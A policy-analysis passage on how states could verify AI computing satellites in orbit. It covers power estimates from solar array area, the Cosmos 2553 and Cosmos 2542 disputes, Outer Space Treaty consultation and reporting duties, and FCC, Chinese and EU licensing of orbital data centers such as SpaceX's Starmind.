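Nearly all satellites run on solar power, so the area of a satellite's panels limits how much computing it can do. If a company spread 20 gigawatts of electrical power across 88,000 satellites, the number in Starcloud's FCC application, each would have an average of about 227 kilowatts.

1. Each satellite would need 20 gigawatts ÷ 88,000, or about 227 kilowatts.
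2. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. Cells that convert 30 percent of it would yield about 408 watts per square meter.
3. Each satellite would need 227,000 ÷ 408, or about 560 square meters of array, roughly the area of two tennis courts.
4. If each accelerator needed one kilowatt, including its share of cooling, networking and the rest of the satellite, the satellite could run roughly 230 of them.

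The calculation assumes that the panels face the Sun squarely, are completely covered with cells, have not degraded, and are always in sunlight. Many satellites in low orbit spend up to about 35 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, which can cut their average power by more than a third. An orbit above the line between day and night mostly avoids the shadow.

An inspector would work in the other direction, estimating the number of accelerators from a measured area. The estimate depends heavily on two quantities that are hard to see from outside. The table gives the most accelerators that 560 square meters could keep running in full sunlight.

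| Cell efficiency | Electrical power | At 0.5 kW per accelerator | At 1 kW | At 1.7 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 152 kW | 305 | 152 | 90 |
| 30% | 229 kW | 457 | 229 | 134 |
| 35% | 267 kW | 534 | 267 | 157 |

The last column is close to the power consumption per chip in Nvidia's first 72-accelerator racks. From the same photograph, one analyst could report 90 accelerators and another 534. They could narrow the range if they knew which cells and chips the operator had bought.

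The International Space Station can be used to test the method. Its original solar arrays cover about 2,500 square meters and were designed to produce up to 240 kilowatts in sunlight. At 408 watts per square meter, an observer would have estimated about 1,020 kilowatts. That is a valid upper limit, but it is more than four times the design output because the station's older cells are far less efficient.

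The area of a satellite's solar arrays limits its average power but doesn't determine how many chips it carries. If each chip is assumed to use one kilowatt, the arrays on Google's test satellite would support one accelerator, although it carries four. Some chips use less power, and a satellite can run its chips in bursts or carry spares that it leaves switched off. A nuclear reactor would remove the limit set by array area, but it would need its own radiators, which other states could see.

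A large solar array could power a radar, radio transmitters or electric thrusters instead of computers, so the size of the satellite's radiators would be a useful second clue. At room temperature, a radiator sheds about as much power per square meter as solar cells produce. A computing satellite would therefore need radiators about as large as its arrays, or half as large if both sides could radiate freely. A communications satellite that sends out much of its power as radio signals would need less radiator area.

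These measurements work better for checking some limits than others. If states agreed that no satellite could have more than 100 kilowatts of solar power, other governments could check arrays from a distance and ask about any that looked too large. Photographs would be almost useless for verifying an agreement not to train certain AI models in orbit.

Negotiators faced this choice over the Limited Test Ban Treaty, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests and banned those in the air, in space and under water. Gleason describes this as shaping the treaty around what each side could check by itself. That October, the United States launched satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space.

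Gleason explains that in American policy, "effective" verification has meant detecting a breach in time if it could change the strategic balance, not catching every violation. The largest ground data centers hold more than 100,000 accelerators, and a state would need about 435 satellites with 230 each to reach 100,000. Trackers might not recognize the purpose of one such satellite, but they would be unlikely to overlook hundreds of very large ones.

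### Cosmos 2553

Russia launched Cosmos 2553 in February 2022, and its defense ministry said the satellite would test new instruments under radiation. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and they later linked Cosmos 2553 to the program. Vladimir Putin denied that Russia intended to place nuclear weapons in space.

Outsiders could check some of the facts. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported that the satellite was in a circular orbit about 2,000 kilometers up. The only other satellites known to be nearby were one dead Russian satellite and 10 dead American ones from the late 1990s. Darren McKnight of LeoLabs suggested three reasons for choosing such an orbit: experiments there would not affect other satellites, other states would have more trouble watching a satellite there, and debris would be less likely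 to hit a satellite that carried a nuclear payload for a long time.

Each of these reasons also fits Russia's account to some degree, since an operator testing instruments might want an empty orbit too. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, then a senior State Department official, made the more specific objection that radiation in that region was higher than in ordinary low orbits, but not high enough for the accelerated electronics testing Russia had described. This is a stronger argument than the strangeness of the orbit, because scientists in any country can measure the radiation and judge for themselves.

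Payload's *Out of Control Russian Satellite Highlights Counterspace Threat* reported that LeoLabs considered the satellite unusually dense, possibly because it carried a dummy warhead. In November 2024 LeoLabs' radars recorded a change in the Doppler signal. When a satellite tumbles, some parts move toward the radar while others move away, so its measured speed differs from the prediction. Images from Maxar confirmed the tumbling. An article in The Japan Times also cited observations by Slingshot, and American analysts thought the satellite might no longer work. Particle News' *Russian Satellite Linked to Nuclear Program Faces Operational Uncertainty*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that later Slingshot data suggested the satellite had partly stabilized.

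Three companies observed the tumbling by different methods, so the evidence for it is good. The evidence for a dummy warhead is much weaker, because a dense satellite could carry shielding, fuel or heavy instruments, and neither a radar echo nor a photograph can identify the material inside. Payload called Cosmos 2553 a prototype weapon, but The Jerusalem Post reported that it is not considered a weapon itself and that US officials believe it tests technology for one.

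That distinction matters legally because the ban in Article IV does not cover a satellite that carries only electronics or a dummy, even if engineers use the results to design a weapon. American officials based their claims partly on unpublished intelligence, so other governments could confirm the orbit and the spinning but not the purpose.

The United States and Japan brought the issue to the UN Security Council on 24 April 2024. Their draft resolution affirmed the ban in Article IV and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that the treaty already contained the ban and that a resolution should cover all weapons in space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to that effect, which received seven of the nine votes it needed. A Russian draft on all space weapons also received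 seven votes on 20 May.

In both votes, the Council was deciding on the wording of a rule, not on what Cosmos 2553 was, and it had no inspectors or agreed data to consult. Porteous sees three weaknesses of relying on national means in this case: Russia could reject the American assessment, no procedure existed for responding to a suspected breach, and other countries got no independent assurance.

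A dispute over a computing satellite could go much the same way. Suppose the United States claimed that a Chinese satellite was training military AI models, and China said it was processing weather images. Both governments might agree on the area of the satellite's solar panels and still have no shared way to find out which claim was true.

### Proposals to share the evidence

In 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would have collected satellite images, mainly of the Earth, to help check arms agreements and watch crises. UN experts concluded in 1981 that the idea was technically feasible. The agency could begin by interpreting other countries' images, then build its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the best satellites and the most to lose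 from sharing them, opposed the plan, and governments never set up the agency.

Canada's PAXSAT studies of the 1980s dealt more directly with identifying satellites. PAXSAT A would have observed other satellites so that analysts could infer their functions from their antennas, solar panels and other visible parts, while PAXSAT B would have observed the ground. Canada did not build the system, but the studies found that engineers could do so with unclassified technology, which would have let a group of states run it without depending on the superpowers' secrets.

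The network that monitors nuclear tests is a working example of multilateral technical means, which are sensors whose data many states share. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories that detect shock waves, sounds and radioactive particles. Most of them already operate, although the treaty has not entered into force. The organization that runs them sends data to the states that have signed, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A group of European Union countries already shares data on objects in orbit from its members' radars and telescopes, mainly to warn satellite operators of possible collisions.

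A shared network could settle simple disputes about orbital computing, such as whether a satellite existed, when it had moved or whether its arrays exceeded a limit. States without good sensors would benefit most. But a government that contributes its sharpest images shows rivals how well its cameras work, so the best evidence would probably stay secret. The network could avoid that problem by buying commercial data or building modest sensors of its own, though it would get less detail.

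Even a good network would not reveal what is inside a satellite. Porteous argues that modern sensors can detect nuclear material from significant distances and that the remaining obstacles are political. Her case is weaker for distant inspection, because radiation spreads out as it travels. Even without shielding, a detector 100 kilometers from a source receives one ten-billionth of what it would receive at one meter. Her proposals therefore include close-approach inspection, with agreed minimum distances between satellites.

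Governments also have to agree to admit an international body. Gleason points to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for states that do not trust one another, because its findings are harder to dismiss than a rival state's. He doubts that governments could create a similar body for space now.

### Verification in UN talks

Governments have argued for decades in UN talks on weapons in space about what they would have to verify. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon because it had a robotic arm, could maneuver and could carry satellites back to Earth. The United States refused. Almost any satellite that can maneuver could ram another, so a ban on potential weapons could cover much of what is in orbit.

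In 2008, China and Russia proposed a draft treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States has called it fundamentally flawed, arguing that nobody can clearly define a space weapon or verify the ban. In March 2023, US ambassador Bruce Turner said there were no "pragmatic or proven proposals" for verifying weapons in outer space.

Gleason writes that the Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons mainly because they might restrict its own plans for missile defense in space, but publicly blamed the difficulty of verification. He argues that the difficulty is real, but that political conflict did more to stop talks on those limits.

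He recommends limiting dangerous behavior instead of counting dangerous systems. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on states not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the Earth. Such a test leaves debris that many countries can track, and nobody needs to decide which satellites count as weapons. But the work a satellite's chips do is mostly invisible, while its arrays and radiators are easier to see, so an agreement on computing would probably have to count systems.

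The Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* stresses precise wording and warns that verification becomes simple monitoring if states detect a breach but do not raise it. A limit on "large computing satellites" would invite the same arguments as a ban on space weapons. A limit on array area would be easier to apply if it specified how to measure folded panels and how to treat satellites docked together.

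Governments are now discussing verification in an open-ended working group on preventing an arms race in outer space, which any UN member can join. The General Assembly created it in December 2024 by merging two rival processes. It is due to finish in 2028, and its mandate covers both voluntary measures and possible elements of a binding treaty. The group deals with weapons and threats in space, not with the amount of computing there.

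## What a state may do about a suspicious satellite in orbit

If a government has studied another state's satellite from a distance and still doubts its purpose, it can send its own satellite for a closer look or ask that state about it. It has no right to board the satellite, because the State of registry keeps control of it and the right to visit applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

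Robotic spacecraft can now dock with a satellite and move it. In February 2020 an American servicing craft, MEV-1, docked with the communications satellite Intelsat 901 to take over its steering. In January 2022 China's Shijian-21 towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite away from geostationary orbit. Intelsat had hired MEV-1, and China was moving its own property, so neither operation needed a foreign government's permission. An industry standard on docking and servicing from the international standards body (ISO, 2022) sets out responsible behavior for companies, but it gives no government a right to take hold of someone else's satellite.

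*McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (Jakhu and Freeland, 2022) sets out 52 rules of existing law, which leave little room for a government to argue that a serious enough suspicion justifies using force or breaking the usual rules. Under these rules, a state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts in answer to a breach, only if another state's breach has injured it and only to bring that state back into compliance. No agreement limits computing in orbit, so operating a computing satellite is not in itself a breach.

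The suspicious government may still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts. It could, for example, refuse to launch the other state's satellites or stop selling it accelerators.

A state that is suspicious of a satellite may also be able to question more than one government. The McGill rules recognize grounds for jurisdiction over a space object besides registration, and the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024) notes that several states may have a legal interest in the same object. If the State of registry refuses to answer, the government of the operator's home country might be more willing, and that government can demand records from the company on the ground.

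### The law on flying close

No treaty forbids a state from flying one satellite near another. Space is free for all states to use, and no state controls the space around its satellites. The main limits come from Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a state to conduct its activities in space with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of other parties. If a state has reason to believe that an activity it plans would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other parties' peaceful activities, it must also consult them before going ahead.

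The treaty defines neither phrase, and two groups of experts have tried to say how both apply to military satellites. The McGill group worked from 2016 to 2022 and adopted its rules by consensus. Breaking Defense's *New legal manual on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive* (2022) reported that experts from Russia, China and the United States agreed that states must not interfere with one another's space activities. The experts took part as individuals, so their agreement does not bind their governments.

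The second group produced the Woomera Manual. Just Security's *In the Woomera Manual, International Law Meets Military Space Activities*, an article by one of the editors, explains that the editors looked at what states say, do and write instead of voting on competing views. Where they found too little state practice, they left the question open. Officials from 24 states discussed a draft in The Hague in June 2022.

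According to an online reader's summary, Beard, Stephens and Koplow's *The Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Operations* concludes that due regard under Article IX is an obligation in its own right and requires a state to give serious attention to the rights and interests of others. The manual also concludes that the article's rule on harmful interference creates a duty to consult, not a general ban, and that gathering intelligence from space is not unlawful in itself.

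The McGill experts wrote that states must refrain from intentional interference "to the extent required by international law", which does not settle how much interference the law forbids. The Woomera reading fits Article IX better, since the article requires a state to consult "before proceeding" but does not say that it must then give up the activity. Other rules cover many of the worst cases. The McGill rules forbid a state to interfere with the radio links that track and command another state's satellite, and the UN Charter forbids threats of force.

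Neither Article IX nor the McGill rule on close approaches sets a minimum distance, a notice period or a limit on how long an inspecting satellite may stay nearby. On a reasonable reading of due regard, the inspecting state should calculate the risk of collision, keep its satellite's thruster exhaust off the other satellite and answer messages from the other operator. But a state that thinks its approach is safe has no duty to announce it.

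The lack of a distance rule matters because an inspecting satellite can look just like a weapon. Azcárate Ortega and Samson (2025), in *Counterspace Capabilities*, describe weapons that wait in orbit, sometimes dormant for a long time, and then maneuver toward a target. They count any satellite used to ram or grab another as such a weapon, even if it had done only harmless work before. *Space logistics* (2025), from the Australian policy institute ASPI, identifies this dual use as a key problem with close approaches and calls for rules and confidence-building measures.

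The operator of a satellite under inspection may try to move it away. No treaty requires the satellite to stay in place or keep its panels in view. The operator might also try to dazzle the inspector's camera with a laser, and the McGill experts could not reach consensus on whether the law allows that.

### American inspectors near geostationary orbit

Geostationary satellites are about 36,000 kilometers up, too far for good pictures from the ground. Even without atmospheric blurring, a telescope one meter wide could show details no smaller than about 24 meters at that distance. A 30-centimeter telescope on an inspector satellite 10 kilometers away could show details as small as about two centimeters.

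The US military inspects objects near geostationary orbit with satellites from its Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). It launched pairs of them in 2014, 2016 and 2022. They drift past other satellites and can maneuver for a better view. The military has announced the program publicly and says the satellites collect information while keeping a safe distance. In 2016 it sent one to look at MUOS-5, a US Navy communications satellite whose engine had failed on the way to its final orbit.

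GSSAP satellites also inspect other countries' satellites. Tracking data from a Russian-run telescope network put some of their approaches at about 10 to 15 kilometers. In January 2022 a GSSAP satellite named USA 270 approached two new Chinese satellites, Shiyan-12-01 and Shiyan-12-02. Commercial tracking data showed the two moving off in opposite directions when USA 270 was roughly 70 kilometers away. One of them then moved to a position with a sunlit view of USA 270.

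Geostationary satellites are comparatively easy to inspect because most travel in nearly the same plane, so one inspector satellite can drift past many. Satellites in low orbit travel in many planes. Turning an orbit through an angle *θ* requires a change in velocity of 2*v* sin(*θ*/2), where *v* is the satellite's speed. At 7.5 kilometers a second, a turn of 10 degrees takes about 1.3 kilometers a second, more than most satellites have fuel for. A state would therefore need many inspectors or a long time to inspect a large computing constellation in low orbit.

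### Cosmos 2542 and USA 245

Russia launched Cosmos 2542 on 25 November 2019 into nearly the same orbital plane as USA 245, an American photographic reconnaissance satellite. Because changing planes takes a lot of fuel, the match suggests that Russia chose its target before launch. The United States had registered USA 245 late, by 16 months, under the "weather or communications" formula.

On 6 December, Cosmos 2542 released a smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543. The Russian defense ministry said the purpose was to assess the technical condition of Russian satellites. But between 20 and 23 January 2020, Cosmos 2542 adjusted its orbit to stay near USA 245. Michael Thompson, an American graduate student who tracked the two from public data, put the distance between them at 150 to 300 kilometers. He noted that Cosmos 2542 had a view of one side of USA 245 as both came into sunlight, and of the other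 side by the time they entered the Earth's shadow.

In February, General John Raymond, the head of the US Space Force, told *Time* magazine that the two Russian satellites had come within about 100 miles (160 kilometers) of the American one. He called the behavior "unusual and disturbing" and said it could create a dangerous situation.

The public data support Thompson's description of the orbit, and Russia's stated purpose does not explain why Cosmos 2542 followed a foreign satellite. The evidence of danger is weaker, because 150 kilometers is more than ten times the distance of the closest reported GSSAP approaches. Raymond objected that the behavior was threatening but did not say it broke a particular rule. An American claim that such approaches are unlawful could also have applied to GSSAP.

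That July, Cosmos 2543 released another object at high speed near a different Russian satellite. US Space Command called this a test of an anti-satellite weapon. Russia said that a small craft had inspected one of its own satellites, endangered no one and broken no rule of international law. The two governments agreed that an object had separated but had no shared procedure for deciding what it was.

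States seldom explain the legal reasons for what they do in space, so these cases are imperfect evidence of what governments think the law is. Still, they suggest that major powers tolerate inspection from tens or hundreds of kilometers away, even when they complain about it. They are much weaker evidence of how states would treat an approach to within a few meters, which an inspector would need to make to look into gaps in a satellite's casing.

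### Asking for consultations

No state is publicly known to have formally used its right under Article IX to request consultations about another state's plans.

Each government judges for itself whether an activity could cause harmful interference and so require consultation under Article IX. China destroyed its own weather satellite in January 2007 without consulting other countries first. In February 2008, before the United States shot down its failing satellite USA 193, James Jeffrey, a deputy national security adviser, said that his government did not believe the operation met the Article IX standard. The United States informed other countries anyway, but avoided setting a precedent that it must consult them before such an operation.

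The article's wording is also poorly suited to suspicions about computing. The activity must be "planned", so a state could argue that the article does not cover a satellite already at work. The complaint must also concern interference with other activities in space, and an AI model running on a satellite does not disturb anyone else's satellite, whatever its developers mean to use it for. Showing that the satellite has a military use would not help the complaining state much either, because on the Woomera reading "peaceful" means non-aggressive, so ordinary military work can count as peaceful.

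A large constellation is easier to challenge because it raises the risk of collisions. Russia or China could cite that risk to request consultations about SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites, then ask what the satellites would compute. The United States could discuss their orbits and decline to answer that question.

### Asking for information

Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, parties report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The article covers more than the Registration Convention because it concerns activities and not only objects.

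The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* explains what a full report could contain. "Nature" covers the type or purpose of an activity, and "conduct" could include the operator, the supervising government, the timetable and the technical approach. For an orbital data center, a state could therefore name the company, describe the kind of computing and report that 81 linked satellites work as one computer, which their separate registrations need not reveal.

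Few states report in this way. IISL counts slightly more than sixty submissions that refer to Article XI in the treaty's history. It attributes the low number to the lack of a set format and of clear guidance on when to report and how much detail to give. States rarely report military missions, and when they report a mission with both civilian and military uses, they usually describe only the civilian ones. A working group of the UN's space committee has a reporting template, and IISL suggests that governments fill it in with information they already collect when they license operators. Submissions would remain voluntary.

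Some lawyers think states already have a duty to be transparent with one another about their activities in space. In *Creating Enforcement Mechanisms for the 1976 Registration Convention* (2009), Lee argues that Article IX must imply this duty, because a state cannot show due regard for others' interests, or judge whether their plans will interfere with its own, unless it knows what they are doing. He thinks Article I, which makes the use of space "the province of all mankind", also supports the duty.

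Lee's practical point is sound, since no government can request consultations about a plan it has never heard of. His argument is weaker as a reading of the treaty, because an unqualified duty implied by Article IX would undo the compromise between Washington and Moscow that produced the qualified wording of Article XI. Lee acknowledges that states can read Article XI as excluding military activities.

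A state can also ask others to help identify an object under Article VI of the Registration Convention, but three conditions narrow their duty to respond:

- The Register and the rest of the convention must have failed to identify the object.
- The object must have caused damage to the requesting state or its people, or be of a possibly "hazardous or deleterious nature".
- The two states must agree on the arrangements for the help.

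Suppose Kenya noticed an unregistered satellite drifting toward one of its own. Kenya could plausibly call the object hazardous and ask the United States or Russia whose it was. If the satellite were instead registered to China and stayed well clear of other satellites, Kenya could not use the article to find out whether it carried accelerators. The article is about identifying objects, and a satellite with a named owner is already identified, even if its stated function is vague.

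### China's complaint about Starlink

The clearest recent example of one government formally questioning another about satellites is China's note of 3 December 2021 to the UN Secretary-General. It concerned two close approaches to China's space station, which had three astronauts aboard each time.

According to the note, the satellite Starlink-1095 had been in a steady orbit about 555 kilometers up. Between 16 May and 24 June 2021 it descended to about 382 kilometers, close to the station's altitude. On 1 July the station moved to avoid a possible collision. On 21 October it moved again to avoid Starlink-2305, which was maneuvering continuously. The Chinese operators said they did not know its maneuvering strategy and could not reliably estimate its path.

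China relied on Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to report immediately any phenomena that could endanger astronauts, and did not request consultations under Article IX. It also asked the Secretary-General to remind all parties that Article VI makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. The note came five months after the first approach and six weeks after the second, so it was more useful as a protest than as a warning.

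The United States replied on 28 January 2022 that US Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case, so the approaches had not met its threshold for an emergency warning. It added that it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact Space Command or the satellites' operator beforehand. In February, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that Chinese authorities had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no answer. He also objected to the United States deciding by itself what counts as an emergency.

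Both accounts could be largely true. The estimated probability of a collision depends on how uncertain each satellite's position is, and an operator who does not know the other's planned maneuvers must allow for more uncertainty. China could therefore reasonably move its station while American analysts, perhaps with better information about Starlink's plans, saw little danger. No outside body compared the two sides' data or determined which side had failed to answer the other.

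The exchange was still useful because the American government answered a complaint about a private company's satellites, as Article VI intends, and other states could read both accounts. But the dispute concerned orbits and dates, which third parties could largely check from tracking data. That data would not show what a satellite's chips were computing.

### Disputes without a court

The McGill rules oblige states to settle space disputes peacefully but let them choose how. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Registration Convention requires states to go to court if talks fail. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague adopted optional rules for space disputes in 2011, but they apply only if both sides agree to use them.

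The Liability Convention gives states the strongest recourse. If talks do not settle a claim for damage within a year, either state can demand a three-member claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Canada and the Soviet Union settled without a commission after the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars in 1981. Other states would have no claim under the convention over a computing satellite that had caused no damage.

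The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a case between states only if both consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, China did so in 1972, and Russia has never given general acceptance. As of 2024 the Court had decided no case directly about space law.

The Court can also give an advisory opinion, which does not need the consent of the states whose conduct is in question. The General Assembly can request one by a vote, and astronomers and lawyers want it to do so for satellite constellations. *Astro-ICJ*, the Outer Space Institute's page for the campaign, gives the failure of an earlier proposal as the reason for turning to the Court. In 2022 several states and astronomical organizations proposed that the UN's space committee set up an expert group on light and radio interference from satellites. The committee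 works by consensus, and the proposal failed in June 2023 because some members did not agree. Michael Byers and Aaron Boley of the institute, at the University of British Columbia, presented the idea of going to the Court that October.

Plans for orbital data centers have made the campaign more urgent. *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth?* (Pultarova, 2026) reported in September that astronomers hoped the Court could help slow the growth in satellites, and that litigants can use its opinions in local cases. After the FCC approved Starmind in November, Andreas Kaufer, the head of the European Southern Observatory, said the decision showed an urgent need for international bodies that can assess activities with cross-border effects (Τα Νέα, *Ο «αστερισμός» τους ενός εκατομμυρίου δορυφόρων της Space X*, 2026).

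Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice do not bind states, and the Court cannot enforce them, though governments and national courts often give them weight. One example of such an opinion is the Court's July 2025 opinion on states' duties over climate change, which the General Assembly requested.

The campaign's question is about light and radio pollution, but to answer it the judges would probably have to interpret "due regard" and "harmful interference", and perhaps explain when a state must consult others. Those interpretations would also bear on close approaches. If the Court held that due regard requires a state to share its maneuver plans, China would have a stronger complaint the next time a Starlink satellite came near its station. The Court would have no obvious reason to rule on whether a state must reveal what its satellites do, including what they compute, unless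 the General Assembly also asked it to.

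## National licensing and supervision of private satellite operators

A government with doubts about a private satellite can also question the state that supervises its operator. That state may already have the answer in a licensing file. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires the "appropriate" state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision".

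Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which in the early 1960s wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies. Under the article, a company may operate in space if a government permits it and takes responsibility for its activities.

The treaty does not identify the appropriate state to authorize and supervise a company. Governments usually license companies based in their territory, and many also license launches from their soil, so a company that launches abroad may need approval from two governments. The treaty also does not specify how closely a government must watch a company after approving its mission.

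A government must make sure its companies comply with the treaty. The treaty does not limit computing, so a government would not breach it by failing to ask how many accelerators a satellite carries. An agreement on orbital computing would affect companies only after each government wrote the limits into its own licensing rules.

### SpaceX's application

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for permission to operate its orbital data centers, and the FCC invited public comments five days later. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes the satellites' orbits, radio frequencies and laser links but gives no figures for power or computing.

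SpaceX designed its orbital data center system mainly for AI work, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh*. The company aims for about 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne of satellite, SatNews (2026) reported. After the FCC approved the system in November, New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reported that each satellite would have a peak power of 250 kilowatts, a span of 70 to 75 meters and 110 square meters of radiators.

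| Subject | Public by November 2026 | Required in the UN Register |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | ten months or more before any launch | after launch, "as soon as practicable" |
| Number | up to 1,000,000 satellites | an entry for each satellite, but no planned total |
| Orbits | 500 to 2,000 km, in shells up to 50 km thick, inclined at 30 degrees or sun-synchronous | each satellite's period, inclination, apogee and perigee |
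| Links | lasers between satellites and to Starlink; radio at 18.3–19.3 GHz down and 28.6–29.1 GHz up | nothing |
| Power | 250 kW peak per satellite | nothing |
| Computing | AI work, with a goal of 100 kW per tonne | the general function, probably the letter C |

A sun-synchronous orbit keeps roughly the same angle to the Sun all year, which can give a satellite almost constant sunlight.

Another state could check the power figure against photographs. At the 408 watts per square meter used earlier for efficient solar cells, 250 kilowatts implies about 610 square meters of array. An analyst who assumed one kilowatt per accelerator would estimate 250 accelerators on each satellite, but the rack that Nvidia designed for Starmind has 72. If each satellite carries one such rack, peak power is about 3.5 kilowatts per accelerator, and the analyst's estimate would be more than three times too high.

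The UN Register has the advantage of describing satellites that exist, while SpaceX's application describes what the company hopes to launch. Some of the company's goals go far beyond the FCC's deadlines. SatNews reported that SpaceX aims to produce 100 gigawatts of satellites a year, or 400,000 satellites at 250 kilowatts each, but the deadlines require only 500,000 by late 2038.

SpaceX asked the FCC to waive those deadlines, along with the bond that operators normally post against missing them. The FCC set deadlines anyway, and SpaceX would lose its authorization if it missed them, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). The main document SpaceX still owes for orbits above 600 kilometers is a final debris plan. These requirements continue the FCC's supervision, but they cover only deployment and debris. SpaceX plans different versions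 of the hardware for different orbits, and it could apparently double the number of accelerators on a satellite without returning to the FCC if the orbits, radio links and debris plans stayed the same.

Another applicant, Orbital, gives a total of about 10 gigawatts of computing for 100,000 satellites in its application (Broadband Breakfast, *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation*, 2026), or an average of 100 kilowatts each. Applicants volunteer such figures, because the FCC's technical form covers radio channels, beams and orbits, not computing.

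### American agencies and the missing license

The FCC licenses radio use and reviews plans for avoiding debris. The FAA licenses launches and checks whether a payload threatens public safety, national security or foreign policy. It asks for the payload's owner, size, weight, orbit, planned operations and any encryption, so its files may contain more information than the UN Register. But the FAA does not rule on matters that the FCC or the Commerce Department already regulates. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce licenses satellites that photograph the Earth, and other officials control exports of sensitive technology.

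None of these agencies licenses computing in space specifically. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers* describes a general assumption in the United States that rules for an activity on the ground also apply to the same activity in space, although many of those rules are impractical there. The lawyers' briefing on Mondaq lists the possible approvals and warns that a company can satisfy one agency and still face objections from another.

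The FCC has become the main reviewer of orbital data centers because satellites need radio links, even if only as a backup. SpacePolicyOnline reported that the FCC, in approving Starmind, held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. In another Mondaq briefing, lawyers question how far the FCC can regulate missions that make little use of radio. The lasers that will carry most of Starmind's traffic need no FCC license.

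Environmental review is also in dispute. In 2025 the FCC proposed to exempt operations in space from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* describes a July 2026 petition asking the FCC to pause all orbital data center applications and study their combined effects. The FCC approved SpaceX's application four months later.

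Lawmakers have tried to fill the gap for more than a decade. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Congress ordered a study in 2015, and later bills would have made one or more agencies responsible for novel missions, but none became law. In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to propose a process, and the department published its proposal in March 2026. The law firm Pillsbury lists in-space computing and orbital data centers among the activities the proposal covers.

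The department is now testing this process, called Space Commerce Certification. A company describes its mission, and the department shows the application to the FCC, FAA, NASA and the Departments of War and State. If nobody raises concerns, the company gets a certificate within 120 days, according to Cooley's *OSC Releases ‘Call for Interest’ in Space Commerce Certification Pilot Program* (2026). The pilot is voluntary, and the certificate has no direct legal effect. Under the Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026), companies still need their FCC and FAA licenses, although the FAA might accept the certificate in place of parts of its payload review. Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* calls it contradictory to describe the program as voluntary while justifying it as too urgent to wait for ordinary rules.

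The pilot could give the government its first regular occasion to examine a computing mission as a whole. The State Department's involvement is also useful, because it would probably have to explain American satellites to other governments under any agreement. But companies answering the call for interest have to describe only their mission's operations, spacecraft and timetable, and the office will keep commercially sensitive details confidential. The office could easily ask for the number of accelerators and the peak power in the full application. Because the pilot is voluntary, though, companies with something to hide would have no reason to take part.

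The FCC also replaced its satellite licensing rules in 2026, but it kept the existing requirements on collisions and disposal. The agency considered it "premature to adopt" special standards for large constellations.

### China and the European Union

China has no general space statute, but regulations from 2001 and 2002 cover registration and launch permits. The owner of a satellite must enter it in the national registry within 60 days after it reaches orbit. Companies need a permit for a civil launch from China, and Chinese owners also need one for a launch abroad, even if they take over the satellite only once it is in orbit. The agency that oversees the defense industry administers these rules.

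China does not publish permit applications for comment as the FCC does, so outsiders know about the Three-Body constellation mainly from its developers and the press. The permit files might contain detailed information about computing hardware, and the government could use them to supervise the company closely, but other states cannot tell whether either is the case. Their best official sources are China's filings with the United Nations, which are slow and brief.

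The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act on 25 June 2025 (Nacimiento 2026, *EU Space Act*). The act would create a common system of authorization, with a register. According to *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback* in The Journal of Space Commerce, even foreign companies serving customers in the EU would have to register and obtain certification, which could take up to 12 months. The American government has objected on trade grounds.

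The act is not yet law. In May 2026 member states still disagreed about its scope and about satellites with both civilian and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reported that on 19 November the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version by 72 votes to one and backed opening talks with the member states. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, had hoped for a final agreement by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*, but that now looks unlikely.

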